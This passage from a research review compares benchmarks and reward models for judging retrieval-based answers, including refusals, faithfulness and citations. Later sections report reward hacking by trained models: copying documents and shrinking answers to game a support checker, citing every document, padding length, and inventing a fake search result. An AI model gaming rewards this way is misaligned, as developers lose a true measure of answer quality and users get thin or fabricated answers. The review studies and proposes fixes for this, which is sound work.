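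| Refusal | Written to order, naming the missing information | A model's ordinary refusal |
| Basis for the label | The documents cannot answer the question | Average score from four language models |

The false-premise questions can't account for much of the gap. Skywork-Reward-8B-v0.2 got about 162 of the 217 abstention pairs right. Even if it got all 53 false-premise pairs right, it must also have gotten about 109 of the other 164 right, or 66%.

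The difference in judging prompts does not explain the result. Jin and colleagues asked judges to choose the assistant that "answers the user's question better", without mentioning refusals, whereas Xu and colleagues gave judges on ContextualJudgeBench a rule in favour of declining. If the prompts mattered most, judges should have found ContextualJudgeBench easier. Coman and colleagues tested the discriminative models with the same set-up on both benchmarks.

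The way the wrong answers were produced is a better explanation. Jin and colleagues print an abstention pair for the question of who composed "I Bet". The documents include one about a synagogue in Miami and one about a jazz album. The refusal, from GPT-4o-mini, explains that the references don't mention the song and offers help with another. The rejected answer, from Mistral-Nemo, gives the composer as "very likely" Richard Rodgers because the references credit him with a song called "I Like to Recognize the Tune", then states that no reference mentions "I Bet". A reward model can identify this as a poor guess without reading any documents.

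A pair from ContextualJudgeBench is harder. The user asks how many feet lower the largest lake in New Hampshire is than Lake Kanasatka. The documents describe both lakes but give neither elevation. The rejected answer also acknowledges that the elevations are missing, but then estimates them at 504 and 510 feet and gives a difference of about 6 feet. It reads like competent reasoning, and anyone who prefers concrete answers would find it much more attractive than a refusal. In the other unanswerable example that Coman and colleagues reprint, about the meaning of "mTOR", the rejected answer is true.

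The labelling in RAG-RewardBench probably adds to this difference. A pair entered the set only if four language models, on average, scored one answer at least a point above the other. If those models scored an invented answer too highly, the pair would either drop out or get the opposite label. The set would then mostly keep inventions that language models score low, and general reward models are likely to score them low too. In ContextualJudgeBench, the label doesn't depend on how persuasive the invented answer is, so the set also includes persuasive inventions.

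The Skywork models lost only 2 to 5 points when the documents were removed, which supports this account. However, a reward model could also score well without the documents just by detecting that they are missing, because declining is then the right response to almost any request to answer from them. This explanation is less likely for the Skywork models, which responded so little to missing evidence in ContextualJudgeBench. The InternLM2 models lost 6 and 12 points, so they may have made some use of the documents.

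The published data are not enough to tell whether the wording of the refusals matters. The ordinary refusal in the "I Bet" pair is friendly and ends with an offer of help, a style that reward models may well learn to favor from general preference data. The refusals in ContextualJudgeBench are drier and list the missing facts. The effect of closely related documents is also unclear, because the two sets differ in their questions and answers as well as their documents.

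A small rerun could separate these causes. Researchers could take the 164 abstention questions without false premises and prepare two versions of each wrong answer, one ordinary and one from a model told to be specific. They could also prepare two versions of each refusal, one ordinary and one written on instruction. Testing the Skywork models on all four combinations would show which change makes accuracy fall so sharply. If it fell only with the specific wrong answers, the gap would come from how convincing those answers are. If it stayed near 75% in all four, the cause would have to be in the questions and documents. A sample of 164 questions would be large enough because the gap to explain is nearly 67 points.

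### Keeping the question fixed and changing the evidence

In PFaithBench, Zhang and colleagues ask each question with and without the key evidence. The benchmark tests models that write answers, but its design would suit reward models well. It measures over-answering, the share of questions a model answers when the evidence is missing, and over-abstention, the share it declines when the evidence is present.

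Averaged across the benchmark's four parts, 34 of the 39 models over-answered more than they over-abstained. This count treats versions of a model with and without step-by-step thinking as separate models.

| Answering model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Both decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3 | 8.6 | 74.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 69.9 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 16.9 | 18.1 | 66.8 |
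| Qwen3.6-27B, no thinking | 27.9 | 6.4 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6 | 2.1 | 41.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 41.7 |

The last column counts a question only if the model answered when given the evidence and declined without it. Qwen3.6-27B with thinking and Olmo-3-7B have the same score in that column for opposite reasons. Thinking doubled over-answering in Qwen3.6-27B but nearly halved it in Qwen3.5-9B, from 32.1% to 17.3%, so it doesn't reliably reduce over-answering.

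Reward models may cause this over-answering, since many developers train on preference data. The results are consistent with that, but Zhang and colleagues did not vary the reward models behind these systems, and the over-answering could have other causes, such as training on questions that always have an answer.

A version for reward models would use one question, one answer *a*, one refusal *d*, and two sets of documents, D+ with the evidence and D− without it. The reward model would get a point only if

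r(D+, a) > r(D+, d) and r(D−, d) > r(D−, a)

where r is its score for an answer given the question and those documents. Random guessing earns 25%. A model that ignores the documents must prefer the same answer both times, so it earns 0%, whereas on two separate splits it would average 50%. In the Ostrey example, "The library opened in May 1932" should win when the council archive is present. If a sentence about the building's architect replaces the archive's date, the refusal should win, with every word of both answers unchanged.

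This would also fix a weakness in ContextualJudgeBench, which takes its answerable questions from one dataset and its unanswerable ones from another. Zhang and colleagues found that when the examples of answering and declining came from mismatched sources, models in training could learn to recognise the source instead of checking the evidence. Any reward model trained on the ContextualJudgeBench pairs could take the same shortcut, because the documents are much longer in one split than in the other.

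Removing the evidence doesn't make the answer false, which makes the results hard to interpret. A reward model that learned a library's opening date in training may still prefer the correct answer to one that declines, and a developer who cares mainly about truth might not object. Test questions about invented places and dates would remove this ambiguity.

### Half-refusals, partial answers and false premises

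Some answers both decline and attempt the question. In a multi-hop pair shown by Jin and colleagues, the user asks for Mikhail Baryshnikov's birth date without naming him. The rejected answer first claims that there is not enough information and that Reference 6 omits the date, then gives the correct date and cites Reference 6. A reward model that relies on refusal phrases would treat this answer as declining, while one that relies on the correct date would give it full credit.

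Sometimes the documents answer only part of a question. If a user asks when the Ostrey library opened and who paid for it, and the documents contain only the date, the best reply gives the date and explains that the documents don't identify who paid. The order of criteria in ContextualJudgeBench has no clear place for this reply, because the first step separates answers that decline from answers that make a substantive attempt, and this reply does both. A strict reading could even rank a complete refusal first, since the documents lack some of the necessary information, although few users would agree.

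Whether a question is answerable is also a matter of judgement when the documents contain a weak answer. One question in the answerable split is how to be a zero-bug programmer. The only document recommends not coding at all, since bugs are unavoidable, and adds a line about prevention and learning from mistakes. The chosen answer repeats this. The rejected answer declines because the document has no detail on testing or code review, which many programmers would consider a fair reason. Skywork-Reward-27B-v0.2 scored the refusal higher and was marked wrong, although it chose the substantive answer in nearly nine out of ten such pairs.

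If a reward model also marks down hedges such as "probably" or "according to one source", training on its scores will make the answering model sound more certain than the evidence allows. Neither test set isolates a penalty for hedging. The "I Bet" answer is both hedged and wrong, so a reward model could reject it for either reason. A proper test would need pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge, with documents that justify the hedge in half of the pairs.

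When a question rests on a false premise, correcting the user may be better than guessing or declining. Someone might ask when Ostrey's library moved to London. "In 1952" would be an invention, and "The documents do not say" would leave the user believing that it moved. A good reply would say that the documents place the library beside the market in Ostrey and mention no move. The 53 CRAG pairs in RAG-RewardBench come closest to testing this, but Jin and colleagues give only one score for the whole abstention subset. A separate score for these pairs would still be imprecise, because a result of 75% on 53 pairs has a margin of error of about 12 points.

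## Can reward models be trained to do better, and do higher scores give better answers?

Training on a few thousand suitable pairs can teach reward models to check answers against documents. With 4,000 pairs, Coman and colleagues raised the best score of a discriminative model on ContextualJudgeBench from 59.7% to 75.2%. There is much less evidence that such gains lead to better answers. In one 2026 experiment, training with a reward for document support raised that reward to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14 and most of its text was copied from the documents.

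### RAGferee's gains, split by split

Coman and colleagues trained four discriminative reward models, with 7, 12, 14 and 24 billion parameters, on the pairs they had made from MS MARCO search questions. The models scored 70.0%, 74.5%, 72.2% and 75.2%, respectively, on ContextualJudgeBench. Even the smallest beat o1, whose plain accuracy on the same test was at most 66.2%. Models trained on only 500 pairs outperformed most of the general discriminative models, and those trained on 1,000 pairs outperformed every earlier model.

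The table compares the largest RAGferee model with Skywork-Reward-27B-v0.2, the best general discriminative model that Coman and colleagues tested.

| Split | Skywork-Reward-27B-v0.2 | RAGferee 24B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | 88.8 | 92.4 | +3.6 |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 23.2 | 81.6 | +58.4 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 76.8 | 87.2 | +10.4 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 61.2 | 75.6 | +14.4 |
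| Completeness, questions | 64.4 | 65.6 | +1.2 |
| Completeness, summaries | 69.7 | 65.3 | −4.4 |
| Conciseness, questions | 43.5 | 76.5 | +33.0 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 49.6 | 57.0 | +7.4 |
| Average | 59.7 | 75.2 | +15.5 |

Two splits, unanswerable questions and conciseness in questions, account for almost three quarters of the gain. Over the other six, the average rises only from 68.4% to 73.9%.

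The four RAGferee models scored between 66.4% and 82.8% on unanswerable questions. This gain is still impressive because all four stayed at 92% or above on answerable ones. When Xu and colleagues prompted judges to value refusals, the weaker judges mostly traded errors on unanswerable questions for errors on answerable ones. Training reduced the first kind of error without increasing the second, although only about a tenth of the training pairs involved unanswerable questions.

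Coman and colleagues also used the pairs to train generative judges, which write only the letter of the better answer. Training raised the judges' consistent accuracy from between 22.3% and 42.4% to between 46.8% and 53.9%. Coman and colleagues conclude that these judges are considerably less effective than the discriminative versions, but a consistent accuracy of 53.9% is compatible with a plain accuracy of up to 77%, so we can't tell from the published scores which design is better.

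### Training without the documents

A reward model might improve just by learning what good answers look like. To test this, Coman and colleagues trained the same four models without the documents. These versions scored 52.3% to 56.9% on ContextualJudgeBench, about the same as general discriminative models (50.1% to 59.7%). On 500 held-out RAGferee pairs, the versions trained without documents scored 51.4% to 55.2%, while those trained with documents scored 77.4% to 83.4%.

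The held-out result is more informative because those pairs come from the same process as the training pairs. If the chosen answers had a recognisable style, the models trained without documents should have learned it. They did little better than guessing, which suggests that balancing the answering models across chosen and rejected answers worked.

However, Coman and colleagues also stopped using the label for document support when they selected these pairs. The models therefore had no training pairs chosen specifically to contrast a supported answer with an unsupported one, which may explain some of the drop. Deleting the documents from the original 4,000 pairs would have been a cleaner test.

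Despite their low totals, the reward models trained without documents could evidently judge something from the answers alone, such as whether an answer addresses the question. They scored no more than 25.2% on unanswerable questions, so they must have averaged roughly 56% to 64% on the other seven splits.

### How much of the gain comes from shared criteria?

RAGferee's rules for choosing pairs closely match the first two criteria in ContextualJudgeBench, refusal and faithfulness. The largest RAGferee model gained 58 points on unanswerable questions and 10 to 14 on faithfulness, but almost nothing on completeness, which the rules don't cover.

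Conciseness doesn't fit this pattern, because the rules don't mention it either. One possible reason is that longer answers have more room for unsupported claims, so the chosen answers in the training pairs may have tended to be shorter. A reward model could then learn to score shorter answers higher.

On RAG-RewardBench, where the criteria differ, the four RAGferee models scored 59.2% to 63.1%, well below the 67.3% to 74.1% of the general models that Coman and colleagues tested. When the team removed the documents from the test, the RAGferee models agreed with the labels more often, scoring 63.3% to 69.2%.

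Coman and colleagues take this as evidence that their models use the documents and that the labels in RAG-RewardBench mostly reflect general preferences. That is plausible, but the RAGferee and RAG-RewardBench criteria also conflict in places. In the conflict subset, a model trained to reward answers supported by the documents could easily prefer the planted false answer. The citation pairs also test a skill that the RAGferee rules don't cover.

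Most of the 15.5-point gain therefore probably depends on the training and test criteria being similar. The gain is still legitimate, because Coman and colleagues used no pairs from ContextualJudgeBench and a developer who wants the same criteria would benefit. But a developer who wants true answers from unreliable web pages, or precise citations, can't assume that a RAGferee model would help.

### RAG-Reward and its effect on answers

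Coman and colleagues did not use their reward models to train an answering model, but Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) did so with theirs in *RAG-Reward*. They built 35,000 training pairs from three kinds of task, of which only the first resembles ordinary retrieval: answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarising BBC articles.

For each task, two of 12 language models wrote answers, and OpenAI's o3-mini compared them on four metrics:

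- **Hallucination:** whether the answer stays within the supplied material, even where that contradicts what the model learned in training.
- **Comprehensiveness:** whether it covers everything relevant.
- **Verbosity:** whether it is concise.
- **Attribution:** whether it refers to its sources, which applied only to the web questions.

The prompt told o3-mini to give more weight to the first two and then choose an overall winner. Unlike the fixed order in ContextualJudgeBench, this weighting lets an answer with a small unsupported detail win if it is much more complete.

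The reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, agreed with o3-mini's labels on 84.3% of the test pairs. The best existing reward model scored 75.9%, and Skywork-Reward-8B-v0.2 scored 68.7%. The comparison favours the new model because o3-mini labelled both its training pairs and the test pairs, so some of its advantage may come from learning o3-mini's particular preferences. When people judged 300 of the pairs, they agreed with o3-mini only 81% of the time, about as often as the new model did.

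Zhang and colleagues then improved two answering models with RAFT, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each answering model writes 16 answers to every prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. After one round, the researchers compared the new answers with those from the original models.

| Who compared the answers | Mistral-7B, new answer preferred | Llama-3.2-3B, new answer preferred |
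|---|---|---|
| The reward model | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| o3-mini | 68.4% | 65.6% |
| People (150 pairs) | 66.0% | Not tested |

A result of 50% would mean no improvement. The human figure matters most, because the reward model chose the training answers and had learned from o3-mini. The human figure has a margin of error of about 7.6 points, so people probably preferred the new answers overall. But on the web questions, the only part that involves retrieval, people preferred the new answer in 31 of 50 pairs. That is 62%, with a margin of error of more than 13 points, so it could still mean no improvement.

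The win rates also don't show what improved, and Zhang and colleagues don't report separately whether unsupported claims or bad citations became rarer after training. One round of choosing from 16 answers is also fairly light optimization, and longer training gives an answering model more opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Reward models for legal answers

These methods suit law because lawyers need to trace claims to their sources. Franzone and colleagues, whose ContextualJudgeBench results appear above, also built LegalRewardBench from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with one passage that supports the answer.

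The researchers gave four language models six versions of each question. Three versions included the supporting passage among nine distracting ones. The other three left out that passage and the rest of its section, and supplied ten distracting passages instead. This resembles the fixed-question test in the previous section, except that the answers can also change.

Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the 2,400 answers. For answerable questions, the criteria, in order, were whether the response attempted an answer, faithfulness, correctness and completeness. ContextualJudgeBench's order doesn't include correctness. For unanswerable questions, the response that declined to answer won. The comparisons produced 1,220 pairs, of which 156 were for testing.

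Franzone and colleagues then trained Ministral-8B, used as an implicit reward model, on different sets of pairs.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on LegalRewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3 |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 67.6 |
| Legal | 61.9 |
| Legal and ContextualJudgeBench | 66.0 |
| Legal, with lengths balanced | 81.8 |
| Legal with lengths balanced, and ContextualJudgeBench | 84.9 |

The legal pairs barely helped in their original form, with a gain of 2.6 points. The gain rose to 22.5 points after the researchers rewrote refusals and rejected answers to resemble the good answers in length and structure while keeping their original faults. They attribute the difference to answer length, which had distracted the model from the evidence.

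That explanation is reasonable, but the test may also have become easier for models trained on the rewritten pairs. The description of the scoring method refers to rewritten refusals in LegalRewardBench itself, and most of the published percentages don't work out to a whole number of pairs out of the test's 156. If the test includes rewritten refusals, a model could score well by recognising their wording. A separate score on unaltered test pairs would show how much this affects the results.

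The trained model also improved on questions about American housing law, from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it answered "Yes" to almost everything and was right on 0.3% of the questions whose answer was "No". Afterwards, it was right on 74.2% of those and 60.7% of the "Yes" questions. Its 4.3-point gain on bar exam questions could be due to chance, and two Qwen models gained no more than 2.6 points on either test. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested whether better scores on pairs lead to better legal answers.

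### A correlation from seven reward models

Jin and colleagues tested more directly whether reward models with higher benchmark scores lead to better answers. They had two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B, write 32 answers to each of 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from MuSiQue. Seven reward models each picked the best answer. The resulting improvement had an average correlation of 0.80 with the reward models' scores on the multi-hop reasoning subset of RAG-RewardBench.

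This is encouraging, but seven reward models are very few. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty in a correlation r from n observations is to convert it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

and add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3). For a single correlation of 0.80 with seven observations, z is 1.10 and the margin is 0.98. Converting the limits back gives a range of 0.12 to 0.97, so the true relation could be almost perfect or very weak.

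Averaging over two language models and two datasets makes the estimate somewhat steadier, but every combination uses the same seven reward models, so an unusual selection would affect all the combinations. If Jin and colleagues had run all 45 models from their main experiment and found the same correlation, the range would have narrowed to about 0.66 to 0.89.

The test was also favourable because HotpotQA and MuSiQue supplied many of the questions in the multi-hop subset, so the benchmark closely matched the task. The correlation provides no evidence about the scores on citations, abstention or conflicts.

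The measure of success was recall, the share of the reference answer that appears in the response. Recall ignores everything else, so in the Ostrey example, an answer that gave the right opening date but cited the wrong document and invented an architect would still get full marks. Recall also favours long answers, though this probably doesn't explain the correlation, because the chosen answers in the multi-hop subset tend to be shorter than the rejected ones.

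### When a support reward teaches copying

Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the answering model, which can then learn ways to earn a high score that were rare or absent before. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, using Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B as the checker. The reward was the share of sentences that the checker classified as supported by the documents. The checker belongs to the MiniCheck family, whose 7-billion-parameter model had scored 83.2% on question faithfulness in ContextualJudgeBench.

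The weakness is simple. A sentence copied from a document almost always has support, whereas a sentence in the model's own words is riskier. In human labels on an existing dataset, 12.2% of the models' own sentences lacked support, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. If s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and original sentences with support, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

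R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Suppose 98% of copied sentences and 90% of original ones are supported. A model that copies a fifth of its sentences scores 91.6%, and one that copies four fifths scores 96.4%, even though the two models' original sentences are equally reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also tried penalties for drifting from the original model and for copying, as well as direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table gives the results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need longer answers. A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

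| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

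Every method raised the reward and lowered the share of answers that matched the references. The penalties mostly replaced one problem with another. When copying was penalized, the model declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions, because refusals also earned a good score.

This exploit depends on rewarding only the share of supported sentences. A reward model that also values completeness would probably give 14-word answers lower scores, though it would have its own weaknesses. A RAGferee model might also mark down some copied text, since it scored well against answers padded with quotations, but a score on fixed pairs doesn't show how well it would judge answers from a model trained to maximize its reward.

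Pham and colleagues propose a different reward, Authored-Sentence Credit. A sentence earns credit only if it is mostly in the model's own words, adds something to the question, and has support in the documents. The method also compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the question, so a copied sentence can't benefit from a good answer around it.

They tested this on four models and five datasets. The share of the models' own sentences that lacked support fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported sentences per answer rose by 46%. In a smaller check, human annotators also found a drop in unsupported sentences, from 33.2% before training to 24.8% after.

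Two language model judges also compared whole answers with those from the untrained models. A result of 50% means no preference.

| Training | Support reward | Preferred by Gemma | Preferred by Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | – | – |
| GRPO, drift penalty | 92.7% | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| GRPO, copying penalty | 90.2% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| Separate reward for each sentence | 92.2% | 49.5% | 48.0% |
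| Authored-Sentence Credit | 90.6% | 51.0% | 49.1% |

The method with the highest support reward produced worse answers than the untrained models, according to both judges. Authored-Sentence Credit earned a lower support reward but kept overall quality about the same. In 75 pairs, people preferred its answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, with no preference in the rest. This difference could be due to chance.

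Models trained with Authored-Sentence Credit declined to answer less often, even when the documents did not contain the answer, and the judge preferred the untrained model's refusals in those cases. Copying is sometimes appropriate. A lawyer who wants the exact words of a statute may be happy with an answer made of quotations, and Pham and colleagues accept that a plain support reward already suits such uses.

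### Exploiting rewards for citations

Rewards for citations have similar weaknesses. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common reward based on the share of the required documents that the answer cites anywhere. An answering model can get full marks by citing every document it receives.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking" and adds a penalty for it. A judge scores from 0 to 1 how well the cited documents cover the steps needed to reach the answer, and separately deducts up to one point for irrelevant citations. This resembles the balance between recall and precision in ALCE, but it relies on the judge to recognise irrelevant sources, and the lenient judges that Leung and colleagues tested would miss some of them.

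Some legal rewards check citations against a known list of laws instead of using a general judge. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) rewards the share of statute citations that correspond to real provisions, and gives zero if an answer cites no statutes. This discourages inventing laws, but a model could score 100% by citing one real statute five times, even if it didn't apply to the case.

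The reward for Thai legal models in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) is harder to exploit. It first checks the format, then checks whether the cited law was among the supplied documents, and finally compares the citations with the correct ones using F1. Citing everything lowers F1, and so does leaving out a relevant section. However, someone has to know the correct citations in advance, which is seldom possible for open questions on the web.

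An answering model may invent its evidence. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned during training to query a database of facts. Asked who directed *Inception*, it wrote a fake search result that listed Barack Obama and Albert Einstein alongside Christopher Nolan, then used the false names in its answer. The critic, a second model that estimates future reward during training, could not distinguish the fake result from a real one.

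A reward model that reads a transcript could make the same mistake, because the invented result appears to support the answer. Developers can prevent this by taking the documents from the search system's records instead of from text that the answering model can write.

### Measuring what a document contributes

Tan and colleagues avoid a learned preference model altogether. Their reward measures how much less likely an answer becomes when a supporting document disappears. For an answer y and documents D, they calculate

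E(y) = log P(y | D) − log P(y | D without d*)

where P is the answering model's own probability and d* is the supporting document whose removal lowers that probability most. The reward is E(y) divided by √T, where T is the number of tokens, and it is zero if E(y) falls below a threshold.

Suppose the answering model writes a 16-token answer about the Ostrey library. The answer's log probability is −8 with the council archive and −24 without it, so E is 16 and the reward is 16/4 = 4. A model that has already memorized the date might give the answer a log probability of −8 with the archive and −9 without it. E would be only 1, and a threshold of 2 would reduce the reward to zero.

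Comparing probabilities in this way can show when a model wrote from memory and added a citation afterwards, which is the problem Wallat and colleagues identified. But it may also penalise an answer that is still good for the user, who can verify it equally well however the model produced it.

The reward doesn't establish that an answer is true, so Tan and colleagues also tried multiplying it by a correctness score. They trained two Qwen3 models with different rewards and tested them on seven datasets. The table gives accuracy on PRGB, which replaces facts with placeholders so models can't rely on memory.

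| Reward | 8B, with reasoning | 8B, without | 30B, with reasoning | 30B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 84.7 | 74.1 | 84.5 | 73.8 |
| Correctness | 86.7 | 76.6 | 85.9 | 76.7 |
| Correctness and citations | 86.6 | 76.4 | 86.4 | 78.3 |
| Document contribution | 88.1 | 76.6 | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| Document contribution × correctness | 89.4 | 77.6 | 88.9 | 79.3 |

On this test, the document reward scored 0.0 to 3.6 points higher than the correctness reward. The combined reward beat correctness and citations together in all four cases, by 1.0 to 2.8 points. These figures don't support Tan and colleagues' claim of an advantage of more than three points in every comparison. The gains are still useful, but they measure only whether answers were right, and the experiment did not include a learned reward model for comparison.

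The answering model can exploit this reward too. Without the division by √T, it learned to write long, repetitive answers until it reached the length limit. Dividing by T instead stopped answers from growing but hindered learning. Copying may also raise the reward, because a sentence taken word for word from a document is very likely when the document is present and much less likely when it is absent. Tan and colleagues did not measure how much their models copied.

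The method also needs someone to mark the supporting documents in advance. If a question has no supporting documents, there is nothing to remove, so the reward can't teach a model to decline to answer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that when a marked document is false, the model may lose reward for giving the true answer from memory.
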